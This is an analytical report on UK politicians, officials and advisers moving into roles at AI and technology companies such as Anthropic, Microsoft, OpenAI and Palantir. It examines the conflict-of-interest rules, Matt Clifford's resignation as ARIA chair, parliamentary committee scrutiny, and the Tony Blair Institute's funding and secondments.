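Acoba's letter and Bicer both describe Tugendhat's role as paid. The register suggests that he was paid in shares. It lists an advisory board seat from 23 December 2025 and a shareholding too small to require registration, but no cash sum (UK Parliament, 2026). MPs have to register a stake of more than 15% of a company or one worth more than £70,000, so Tugendhat's was worth £70,000 at most.

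Tugendhat received the standard conditions and, like Booth-Smith, was barred from lobbying contacts in other governments and organisations to win business. He told Acoba that he would advise on improvements and expansion and have no contact with the government. He joined the board almost 18 months after leaving office, so the "two-year ban" in The National's report applied to this job for little more than six months. The ban had ended before the report appeared. As an MP, he is still subject to the Commons ban on paid lobbying.

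Tugendhat may have connections to the industry besides Brox. A speaker biography from May 2026, ICDS's *Tom Tugendhat*, describes him as an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies) and says he advises "companies in artificial intelligence".

Acoba had a possible conflict of interest in these cases. Michael Prescott was on the panels that considered all four applications from Sunak, Booth-Smith and Tugendhat. Prospect's *Where do politicians go when it is time to leave the stage?* (2025) identified him as managing director of Hanover Communications, a registered lobbying firm, and objected that a body policing access to government should not include people who sell that access. It did not link Hanover to Anthropic, Microsoft or Brox, and Prescott was one of at least five people on each panel.

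### George Osborne and Nick Clegg, who needed no clearance

The two years in which former ministers must seek advice ended for Clegg in May 2017 and for Osborne in July 2018.

OpenAI announced Osborne's appointment in December 2025, and he started in London the following month. He runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build AI infrastructure, teach people to use AI and introduce it into public services. GMX's *Ex-chancellor George Osbourne joins OpenAI* reports that the programme had already engaged with more than 50 countries. According to The Independent, Osborne called OpenAI "the most exciting and promising company in the world right now" and said its leaders cared deeply about developing AI responsibly and spreading the benefits. He was chancellor from 2010 until July 2016, and OpenAI was founded in December 2015, but none of the reports on his appointment links it to a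 decision he made at the Treasury. His pay isn't public, and he doesn't have to register it because he no longer sits in Parliament.

Osborne's job is to deal with governments, yet he is free to lobby British ministers for OpenAI, while Tugendhat had to accept a lobbying ban to advise a market research company. The UK is also an obvious country for the programme to approach, since its government signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 on using AI in the public sector.

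Clegg was deputy prime minister in the coalition government from 2010 to 2015, before AI became a major political issue. No report links his later jobs to a decision he made about AI. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018, more than three years after leaving office. He reported to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and represented the company to governments on both sides of the Atlantic. City AM valued the shares he accumulated at more than $19m.

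Clegg left Meta in January 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to advise Microsoft and Anthropic*. In March 2026 he joined the board of Nscale, which had just raised $2bn and has a $14bn contract with Microsoft to build a data centre in Texas. Clegg said he joined because the world needs credible AI companies outside China and the American west coast. City AM thought he had a point, but noted that he stood to benefit if he was right.

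### Palantir's 32 recruits

Palantir also hired widely from the civil service and the armed forces. *The Palantir pipeline*, an investigation by Young, Tucker and Cadwalladr (2026) for the news site The Nerve, counted 32 people with senior backgrounds in government or the wider public sector who had worked for or advised the company since 2012. It found another 37 current staff who had come from middle-ranking public jobs.

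They named most of the 32 and gave their old and new roles. They did not set out their criteria, but they counted generously. Some of those named were outside advisers rather than employees, and at least two advised Palantir through Global Counsel, the consultancy co-founded by the Labour peer Peter Mandelson. Sir John Sawers, a former head of the intelligence service MI6, is on the list because he arranged a meeting between Palantir's chief executive and the head of the civil service. Isaac Levido co-founded a consultancy that Palantir hired, and the only earlier job listed for him is running Conservative election campaigns, which is not a public post.

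Palantir replied that 14 of the 32 no longer worked for or with it, and that some had stopped as long as five years earlier. It thought The Nerve should not have included the six who were military veterans. It said thousands of people had worked for Palantir in the UK over the period, and rejected any suggestion of a "revolving door" strategy.

The reply makes the figure of 32 less striking, but 18 people were still working for Palantir or advising it. The comparison with thousands of employees doesn't help much, because most of them presumably weren't hired to deal with the government. Neither side has said how many of the people who handle Palantir's government business used to work in government, which would be more useful to know. The Nerve made no similar count for other companies, so its investigation can't show whether Palantir is unusual.

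Some individual cases are stronger evidence than the total. Laurence Lee was second permanent secretary at the Ministry of Defence, one of its most senior officials, and helped write its AI strategy in 2022. He met Palantir at least nine times between 2021 and 2023, then joined it in 2024 as an adviser to the chief executive. That is far more contact with a future employer than Sunak or Booth-Smith had with Anthropic, though meeting a large supplier this often may have been a normal part of Lee's work. Indra Joshi, who led the creation of the NHS's AI laboratory, became Palantir's director of health, research and AI in 2022 and stayed for two years. The Nerve said there was no suggestion of criminal wrongdoing by anyone it named.

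More than two-thirds of the recruits came from defence and health, the areas that provide most of Palantir's £670m in known UK government contracts. Palantir needs people who understand the hospitals and armies it sells to, though critics might see officials moving to a company they had helped. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about military AI, found that Palantir deliberately hires middle-ranking staff who have used its software and know how its biggest customers work. Such staff may have to judge for themselves whether using the software at work counts as official dealings with Palantir, and so whether they need clearance.

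Elizabeth David-Barrett, who runs the Centre for the Study of Corruption at the University of Sussex, told The Nerve that an official's relationship with a company before joining it is itself a risk, because the official might favour the company in the hope of working there. She said regulators tend to assume the risk begins once someone changes jobs. Such favouritism could in theory amount to bribery, but she thought it would be very hard to prove.

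### What the companies say they want, and what critics think they are buying

The companies say they want judgement and experience. *UK's ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that Anthropic told AFP Sunak would bring "valuable strategic perspective". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said Osborne's move reflected a shared belief that AI is becoming "critical infrastructure", according to AGCC's *Former chancellor George Osborne hired by OpenAI*. Microsoft's assurances to Acoba mostly covered what Sunak would not do, such as lobby the government or advise on UK policy. Palantir spoke of the "immense value" of veterans' experience.

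Critics disagree about what else the companies might be getting. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP quoted in The National, suspected that they wanted to weaken regulation. Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption told The Nerve there was "no doubt" that companies hire officials for privileged insight into government and a commercial advantage. openDemocracy counted Sunak as part of Anthropic's "arsenal" when it attacked Matt Clifford's move to the company. City AM accepted that the companies were paying partly for access, but thought they also wanted knowledge of how Whitehall makes policy and what worries civil servants. The Spectator Australia argued that the companies want legitimacy more than influence, and that respected British politicians make them look trustworthy to governments everywhere.

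Sunak's fees alone can't show that Anthropic and Microsoft were paying for influence, although they are the most striking evidence that the companies want more than advice. Other clients also pay high rates for a former prime minister's time. He advises the investment bank Goldman Sachs for about £6,300 an hour on the register's figures, which is between the rates Anthropic and Microsoft pay. His four registered speeches between May and November 2025 earned about £26,000 to £63,000 an hour, and the clients included a South Korean newspaper group and an American sports business publisher, which had no obvious stake in British AI policy.

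Other industries also hire former politicians. Prospect reviewed the jobs of 150 former ministers and special advisers since 2023 and found 35 who had worked for registered lobbying firms and at least 11 with approval for paid roles at defence companies. It counted ten of Sunak's former ministers as having gone into finance, including Sunak himself because of his Goldman Sachs job. It did not count AI companies separately, but one of its defence examples, the German company Helsing, makes AI systems for the military and had hired three former politicians.

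The timing of the appointments is more informative. Anthropic hired Sunak and Booth-Smith, and Microsoft hired Sunak, while both men were under lobbying bans and the government was deciding how to regulate AI. If either company had mainly wanted someone to lobby British ministers, it could have waited or hired someone with no ban. The timing therefore fits The Spectator Australia's and City AM's explanations better than Sobel's. It does not rule out Sobel's, because the bans had about a year or less to run when the jobs began, and a company might well hire someone early for contacts he could use later. Parliament's own bans on paid lobbying make that less likely to succeed with Sunak and Booth-Smith, as long as they stay in Parliament and those rules work.

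Much of the work is also abroad. Booth-Smith's job covers Europe, Osborne's covers any country that wants OpenAI's help, and Clegg spent much of his time at Meta dealing with Washington and Brussels. The British rules exist mainly to protect the British government, so they do little to stop a former politician from using the standing he gained in office to win over a foreign government. Acoba came closest to addressing this when it banned Booth-Smith and Tugendhat from lobbying overseas contacts to win business, but it did not impose the same ban on Sunak, who probably had the best foreign contacts of the three.

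The argument that companies are buying legitimacy is plausible but hard to test, because almost any well-known recruit would fit it. The argument about access is easier to test, and Osborne is the best test case. The rules don't stop him from meeting ministers on OpenAI's behalf, so if the company hired him for access to the British government, he should start to appear in the published records of ministers' meetings.

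## Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic and the response of the Commons science committee

Matt Clifford planned to work for an AI company while holding a public post, unlike Sunak, Booth-Smith and Osborne, who had all left government by the time AI companies hired them. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic and would stay on as chair. Five days later he announced his resignation. Because MPs had demanded an explanation, the government has described in some detail how it handled the conflict of interest.

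### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm that invests in new technology companies, and became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) gives the dates of his other public posts. He was Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit from August 2023 until the summit ended on 2 November, and joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board the next day. After Labour won the 2024 election, he spent six weeks leading the review for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 13 January 2025 he became Starmer's AI opportunities adviser. The appointment was for a year, but he left at the end of July for family reasons and remained ARIA's chair, as Research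 Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reported.

Almost exactly a year later, on 31 July 2026, officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to Chris McDonald, the science minister at BIST, the department that sponsors ARIA. In a letter, McDonald (2026) told the science committee that officials had assessed whether they could reduce the actual or perceived conflict enough for Clifford to remain chair. They concluded that they could, and agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary in August.

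The move became public on 2 September. Clifford was to be managing director of international affairs, a full-time job dealing with governments outside North America. Anthropic said he would report to its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, and join a 70-person policy and global affairs team, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The company also said the job would not conflict with his work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

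Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, disagreed. On 4 September she wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she argued that Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and the commercial information it holds, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford withdraw from particular discussions or decisions.

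Clifford decided to resign on Sunday 6 September and announced it the next day. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a replacement. Onwurah said Clifford had made the right decision but that "important questions remain".

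A second committee chair, Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee, sent Reynolds six questions the same day in a letter titled *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, how much the department had considered appearances, and whether it would publish its assessments. He also complained that BIST had not told his committee about the resignation. Byrne asked for an answer by 11 September, but Reynolds does not appear to have published one. The government also does not appear to have named a new ARIA chair by early December, a month after Clifford was due to leave.

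### The rules that covered him

The Business Appointment Rules did not apply to Clifford because he was not a minister, special adviser or civil servant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) calls him a "ministerial direct appointee". He therefore came under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, both as an adviser and as ARIA's chair. The Code requires appointees to declare any private interest, including those of close relatives, that conflicts, or could appear to conflict, with their public duties.

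Clifford also had to accept 15 conditions as Starmer's adviser. They barred him from making new investments in companies whose main business was AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure, and from taking part in public procurement decisions. He also agreed to try to sell his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than it was worth when he signed, so that he couldn't profit from any rise in its value during the appointment. He had sold it by February 2025. His declaration that month listed about 40 direct investments, but none in Anthropic.

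The published conditions were much less detailed about what Clifford could do after he left the role. He needed permission to take another job while he was an adviser, but not afterwards. For ten weeks after leaving, he had to stay out of investment decisions and could not give Entrepreneur First investment advice. He also had to discuss with the permanent secretary whether he knew anything confidential that should affect his future investments. The ten weeks ended in early October 2025, nearly 11 months before he joined Anthropic. None of the conditions stopped him from lobbying for an AI company once he had left.

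A senior special adviser who left Downing Street on the same day would have needed the Civil Service Commission's advice before joining Anthropic, and would almost certainly have been banned from lobbying until the end of July 2027. Clifford had written the government's AI plan, which gave him more influence over AI policy than most special advisers have, so it is hard to see why the rules should treat him more lightly. At most, there is a case for a shorter ban, because outside advisers often serve briefly and part-time, and fewer of them might agree to help if they lost two years of work in their own industry.

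The ARIA chair raised a different problem because Clifford still held it, so officials had to decide whether one person could do both jobs. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) quotes his resignation post, in which he wrote that he had completed his first full term "last month", in August. The department was therefore agreeing safeguards for a chair whose term was ending anyway, when it could easily have let him go and looked for someone else. Ministers may have promised him a second term before they heard about Anthropic. McDonald's letter does not mention the term.

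### The five safeguards

According to McDonald, officials agreed in August that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that there would be protections against the use of ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage. After Clifford resigned, the interim permanent secretary agreed five further measures for Clifford's last two months as chair. On McDonald's account, the department took more precautions once Clifford was leaving than when he meant to stay, though there may have been other measures in August that McDonald does not name.

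#### Recusal from decisions

Clifford had to withdraw from any discussion or decision that could influence the AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic "a disproportionate benefit", directly or indirectly. This was broader than Anthropic's promise of 2 September, which covered only "Anthropic-related business".

Recusal works best when there is a clear decision and an obvious beneficiary. If ARIA's board had to choose between two projects and one would pay Anthropic for its models, Clifford could leave the room and the minutes could record his absence. Recusal works less well for decisions about ARIA's general direction. Moving money from AI to neurotechnology, for example, might affect every AI company, and nobody could say with confidence whether it would affect Anthropic disproportionately. McDonald did not say who would judge. Clifford would have to miss a good deal of ARIA's business if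 he applied the test broadly, but would help make decisions that affected his employer if he applied it narrowly.

Recusal also does nothing about decisions already made. McDonald says when officials learned of the job, but not when Clifford and Anthropic began discussing it, or whether Clifford withdrew from anything at ARIA in the meantime. Elizabeth David-Barrett warned about Palantir's recruits that the risk starts before someone changes jobs, and that applies here too. There is no evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic during those months, but the safeguards could not have prevented him from doing so.

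#### Confidential information

Clifford also had to make sure that nothing he learned as chair was used to Anthropic's advantage, and to keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA had to avoid inappropriately sharing sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector.

ARIA's staff can leave the chair off an email or remove a paper from his pack, and an auditor could later check that they did. But Clifford's compliance also depends on his honesty, because he could not forget four years of ARIA's business. He might know which fields the agency planned to fund, or which young companies were running short of money. Even someone trying hard to follow the rule might struggle to separate what they learned at ARIA from what they learned as an investor.

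The usual remedy is to wait until the information goes out of date. In its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, Acoba was partly reassured that 14 months had passed since Sunak last had access to government information, though it still found it hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. Sunak had also confirmed that he would not advise on specific UK policy. Clifford had no gap between ARIA and Anthropic. As prime minister, Sunak had seen far more than the chair of a research agency would, but Clifford's knowledge was more recent and much closer to Anthropic's business.

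#### No new partnerships

McDonald ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic while Clifford remained chair. Clifford also had to stay away from papers and discussions about possible partnerships.

This is the strongest of the five because it replaces a judgement with a flat ban that outsiders could check. It has two gaps. First, McDonald does not mention existing agreements, and Stan, citing the technology news site Sifted, reports that ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic. A licence is much less significant than a research partnership, though, and many organisations presumably have one. Second, the ban was due to end with Clifford's time as chair, so from 7 November ARIA could negotiate with Anthropic again, and its former chair would be one of Anthropic's senior executives.

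#### Use of his position

The fourth safeguard barred Clifford from using his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or letting anyone think he was doing so. Even if he left ARIA out of his speeches and introductions, a minister from another country who met Anthropic's new managing director could easily find out that he also chaired a British research agency, and might assume that the British government trusted the company. He could remove that impression only by giving up one of the jobs.

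Anthropic was also not supposed to receive better access to government than other organisations. Yet the letter does not ban lobbying, and McDonald's list omits the instruction Acoba had given Sunak and Booth-Smith not to approach the government for Anthropic. Clifford's job covered governments outside North America, which appears to include Britain's. As chair of ARIA, he would also have had reasons to talk to BIST, the department that sponsors the agency and leads on business policy.

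#### Anthropic's public positions

Under the last safeguard, Clifford was asked to consider whether anything Anthropic said in public could reasonably appear to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and to raise any concern early. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced systems. An executive at the company who also chairs a public funder of AI research might well have to consider whether that call appears to conflict with his public role. But Clifford would make the first judgement himself, and McDonald did not say what would happen once he had raised a concern.

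#### Who was checking

ARIA had to report to BIST every two weeks on any use of the safeguards. Three or four reports would have been due between McDonald's letter and 6 November, and he did not promise to publish them. ARIA's chief executive had to make sure that the board understood the arrangements, which was awkward because chief executives normally answer to the chair. Kathleen Fisher, an American computer scientist, was due to take that post in February 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025).

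The safeguards were probably good enough for a few weeks, while a search for a successor was supposedly under way. They would have been much weaker as a permanent arrangement, which officials had accepted in August. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, but he asked officials to look at how BIST could manage conflicts of interest better.

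None of the letters between the two committees and the government mentions Clifford's seat on the advisory board of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. His declaration of February 2025 listed the seat as continuing, and one of its conditions described him as the institute's vice-chair. He may have given up the seat since. If he hadn't, it was arguably a more direct conflict than his role at ARIA, because the institute works with Anthropic on the safety and security of the company's models.

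ARIA also has a tie to Google. ARIA's *Board and advisors* lists Sir Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, among its advisers. An adviser presumably has less say over funding than the chair, so the conflict is smaller, but Hassabis could learn some of the same information as Clifford. McDonald, who was answering questions about Clifford, described no safeguards for Google.

### Clifford's account and his critics'

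Clifford said he joined Anthropic because no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and because people everywhere want a say in how AI is built and used. He thought Anthropic took that seriously. He presented his resignation as his own choice, made to avoid a distraction for ARIA, and said he had agreed to stay until November "with appropriate safeguards against potential conflicts in place".

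The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out. Clifford told one critic on X that nobody had asked him to resign, and no evidence has emerged that anyone did. Stan thinks the same facts fit both versions, which seems right. On Wednesday Clifford had intended to keep both jobs, but Onwurah published her letter on Friday, and by Sunday he had changed his mind. The department had already cleared the arrangement, so no formal process required him to go. Criticism is the most likely explanation, even if nobody directly asked him to resign.

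Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, made the harshest case against Clifford in openDemocracy. Darling argued that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who had made his contacts in a job where he was supposed to champion them. He also thought it untenable for an Anthropic executive to see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. The company had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, one of them for a reported $400m.

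The point about takeovers is good because it identifies a specific use for information that Clifford would still have after recusing himself. But it is hypothetical, since Darling named no ARIA-funded company that Anthropic had tried to buy, and Clifford's job is to deal with governments rather than acquisitions. Darling also overstated how long the problem would last, writing that Clifford would stay at ARIA for six months when the agreed period was two.

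Clifford's resignation from ARIA ended the conflict between his two jobs, but he could still call the ministers and officials he had advised, so Darling's complaint about his contacts still applies. Darling wanted a legal cooling-off period for policymakers who move to companies affected by their work.

Others in the industry were pleased. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, a trade body for young technology companies, joked on X that Clifford would help Anthropic remain "the most British-coded major lab". Darling suspected that some of the congratulations came from people who still saw Clifford as a possible source of ARIA money. That is speculation, but holding both jobs does create a difficulty, because researchers and founders who want a grant have a reason not to criticise the chair's other employer.

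### Letters, hearings and inquiries

Onwurah intervened quickly and probably effectively. Parliament's website files her letter as *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). The committee does not appear to have ever opened an inquiry into the revolving door between government and AI companies, although the Guardian had described it as monitoring the issue since December 2025.

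In an inquiry, a committee publishes terms of reference, invites anyone to submit written evidence, and questions witnesses in public. It then agrees a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within two months. A letter is much quicker because the chair can send it within days of a news story. But the minister chooses what to answer, nobody else gives evidence, and the committee makes no findings. McDonald's reply, for example, disclosed dates and safeguards but only summarised the August assessment.

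The committee held a one-off hearing with ARIA on 3 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the news about Anthropic. The witnesses were Clifford and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Onwurah told them it was the committee's first opportunity to question the agency about its work. Clifford had stopped advising Starmer about a month earlier, so a question about his next job would have been reasonable, though nobody could have known what it would be.

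Besides writing letters, select committees can send for "persons, papers and records". Someone who refuses a formal summons may be in contempt of Parliament, though the punishment can be light. In 2019 the Commons admonished Dominic Cummings, the political adviser who later championed the creation of ARIA, for refusing to give evidence to another committee, and it imposed no other penalty. A Commons committee also cannot, on its own authority, order an MP or a peer to attend, so it could summon Clifford or Osborne but could only invite Sunak, Tugendhat or Booth-Smith.

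Byrne's committee has since had a dispute with Anthropic that is unrelated to Clifford. In November, Byrne asked the company for the full version of a report by METR, an independent organisation that had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had removed parts of the published version. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, refused the request on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. If the committee wanted Anthropic's records of its discussions with Clifford, it would probably start with a similar request and might get the same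 answer.

### The science committee's smaller remit

Commons committees mostly shadow government departments, so the abolition of DSIT left Onwurah's committee without a department to shadow. In August she had written to ministers to find out where DSIT's teams were going, because they had not confirmed press reports, according to Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. The Commons was due to settle the committee's future on 14 September. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) set out the plan the day before. Onwurah's committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, as it had been before DSIT's creation in 2023, and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice. Byrne's committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and take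 the lead on BIST and its public bodies, which include ARIA. Both committees were using their new names by late September.

McDonald sent the government's only published explanation of the Clifford case to a committee that had just lost formal responsibility for ARIA. He still used the committee's old name when he addressed Onwurah.

On 15 September the committee heard from six witnesses, including Hallas, about DSIT's closure. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) classes this as a "non-inquiry session". According to the same page, the committee does not look at individual cases or specific complaints, so it probably would not investigate another appointment at a reader's request.

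The narrow remit may restrict the committee less than its wording suggests. Before 2023 the committee had the same formal remit and still held an inquiry into the government's plans for the agency that became ARIA. Onwurah could probably justify looking at how AI companies affect scientific advice to government. But ministers at BIST now answer first to another committee, which they could cite if they wanted to avoid her questions.

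Byrne's committee has the clearest right to investigate what happened at ARIA. It can ask for the August assessment, question the next chair and follow up McDonald's promise to improve the handling of conflicts. Onwurah's questions had focused more closely on ARIA, but Byrne also asked Reynolds in his September letter whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

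Since then his committee has concentrated on the safety of AI systems. It called Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, planning to discuss independent testing of AI models, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and international rules. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* linked the hearing to an inquiry into Britain's economic strategy for AI, which it attributed to the government but which was probably the committee's own. Anthropic sent Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, as its spokesman to answer MPs' questions about its safety record. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* described him as the company's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The conditions on his job had ended in July.

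The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the Cabinet Office, would be the natural one to ask why an adviser like Clifford needed no clearance for his next job. It may also have grounds to scrutinise AI policy. Narayan works from the Cabinet Office, and a minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. But the boundaries between committees are not rigid. When Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September, Narayan (2026) answered within a week and agreed to meet him in October.

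## The Tony Blair Institute, secondments and appointments from industry

Tony Blair takes no salary for promoting AI to governments. He needs no clearance for new jobs because he left office in 2007, and he doesn't have to register his earnings because he does not sit in Parliament. The money goes to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a not-for-profit organisation that he set up in 2016 and of which he is the only legal member. A donor to such an institute helps pay for policy papers, staff who brief ministers and sometimes people who work inside a department. The donor doesn't have to hire a politician, and may not even have to ask for anything if the institute already shares its views.

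### Who pays for the institute

TBI's main donor is Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle, an American database and cloud computing company. Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257m since 2021, according to Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*. Their reporting partner, Lighthouse Reports (2025), divides this into $130m that Ellison gave between 2021 and 2023 and $218m that he had pledged since. These figures are fairly solid because the reporters took them from TBI's accounts and American non-profit records, although TBI may not yet have received all of the pledged money. Oracle earned £1.1bn from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and September 2025, when the reporters published their investigation.

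Bicer's statement that TBI gets most of its money from Ellison is less certain. The $130m averages about $43m a year, while TBI's turnover in 2023 was $145m. Unless Ellison gave most of the $130m in 2023, he provided well under half of TBI's income that year. The later pledge could have taken his share above half, depending on how many years it covers. TBI's turnover rose to $161m in 2024, when it had an average of 786 staff, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). British think tanks such as Policy Exchange had incomes of about £4.3m.

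Other technology companies pay TBI through its Global Network for Change, a membership scheme for businesses. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, found Microsoft, Amazon and Uber in internal membership lists. Membership costs at least $25,000 a year. Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, cites an anonymous source who said at least one company had paid £500,000. TBI refused to answer questions about this, and no document confirms it.

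Members get "networking" at events such as party conferences. TBI planned 21 events at Labour's conference in September 2026, with 14 ministers due to speak. ServiceNow, an AI and cloud company with several defence contracts, was a "strategic member", one of the higher membership tiers. Its president was to introduce a conversation with Wes Streeting, the defence secretary.

Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption said the scheme "looks and smells like" cash for access. TBI replied that it had done nothing improper, that it does not lobby for members and that many organisations use sponsorship to pay for events. The last point is fair, and TBI did say which companies were supporting the events, but it did not say that they also belonged to a paid network. Nothing reported from the documents shows that TBI sold anyone a private meeting with a minister.

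### What the institute proposes and how it reaches ministers

TBI argues that governments should rebuild themselves around AI. In May 2024 it proposed a "single front door" to NHS data, with the data held outside the NHS but under government control. In February 2025 it published a plan for a National Data Library, which would bring together data from across government. Two weeks earlier Ellison had told Blair on stage in Dubai that Britain's health data was too "fragmented", a word TBI's plan also used for the country's data infrastructure. The two men probably agreed already, though critics make a lot of the timing, because TBI had called for easier access to NHS data nine months before its plan came out, and two weeks is a short time to write a long report.

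Geoghegan and colleagues used freedom of information requests to trace TBI's contacts with government. Within two months of Labour's election win, a health official met Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, and asked her to help design a public consultation on patient data. Refsum later joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan. The plan included versions of both proposals TBI had made in May 2024. Blair also met Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, privately and told him there was "no other solution to productivity" than AI. He encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle sent his officials TBI's early work on the National Data Library and told them to work with the institute on it.

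Bicer mentions that TBI advised the Treasury on using AI across government, but does not say who gave the advice or whether the Treasury followed it.

TBI says that it and Oracle are separate, and that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was no conflict of interest because donations are ringfenced, meaning that TBI can spend them only on agreed purposes. TBI says in its accounts that having a range of funders strengthens its independence.

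Even if ringfencing stopped Ellison's money from paying for a paper on NHS records, the staff writing it could still worry about a donor who supports much of the rest of the organisation. In an August 2024 paper, TBI found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on a system run by Oracle, and called using a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". Favouring a donor's product over a competitor's is hard to reconcile with a policy of not advocating for any provider, although TBI may have preferred Oracle's system on its merits, and Palantir's work for the NHS was controversial.

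The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, and some described their work as "tech sales" for Oracle. Several had left because of Ellison's influence, so they may not be typical. Much of what they described happened in Africa rather than Britain. Awo Ablo, a senior TBI figure, came to sit on the boards of both TBI and Oracle, a fact that does not depend on the staff's accounts.

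Ellison does not seem to pay for everything TBI wants to do. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva) quotes insiders who say he was going to fund a new team building AI tools but changed his mind, and TBI went ahead with money from elsewhere. This is some evidence that TBI is independent of him. The project also creates a new conflict of interest, because TBI advises ministers to use more AI and hopes to sell the tools to governments, though the insiders expected most customers to be in the Gulf.

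The plan also makes DSIT's lobbying restrictions on Liam Wilkinson, its former head of AI incubation, look worse. When he left to become an engineer at TBI, the department exempted work "aligned with government policy" from his lobbying ban. That exemption might be harmless if he only wrote policy papers, but it is risky when his employer may want to sell software to his old colleagues.

### How a secondment works

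In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a limited time. The host normally directs the daily work, but the secondee keeps their old job and expects to return to it. The employer may keep paying the salary, or the host may reimburse it. If the employer pays, a government department gets free help from someone whose career still depends on an outside organisation.

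In *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, an investigation for openDemocracy, Shone (2026) found that companies or institutes had seconded several people to DSIT, or to Kyle before he became a minister.

| Secondee | Lent by | Lent to | Period | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed employee | Faculty | Kyle, in opposition | One day a week for two months, 2024 | Faculty |
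| Emily Middleton | Public Digital | Kyle, in opposition | Before the July 2024 election | Not reported |
| Unnamed employee | Faculty | DSIT | Four months from October 2024 | Not reported |
| Tom Westgarth | TBI | DSIT | 11 months from November 2024 | TBI |
| Laura Gilbert | Ellison Institute of Technology | DSIT | Four months in 2025 | Not reported |

#### Tom Westgarth

Westgarth was a senior policy adviser at TBI and is the clearest case of an outside organisation paying for someone to work on AI policy. On LinkedIn, he wrote that he gave DSIT "strategic steer" on the priorities in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and he claimed a key role in drafting it. Matt Clifford's review for the plan had ended in early September 2024, two months before Westgarth arrived, and the government published the plan the following January. So he could have worked on the later drafts but not on the original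 review. He may also have overstated his role, as people often do on LinkedIn.

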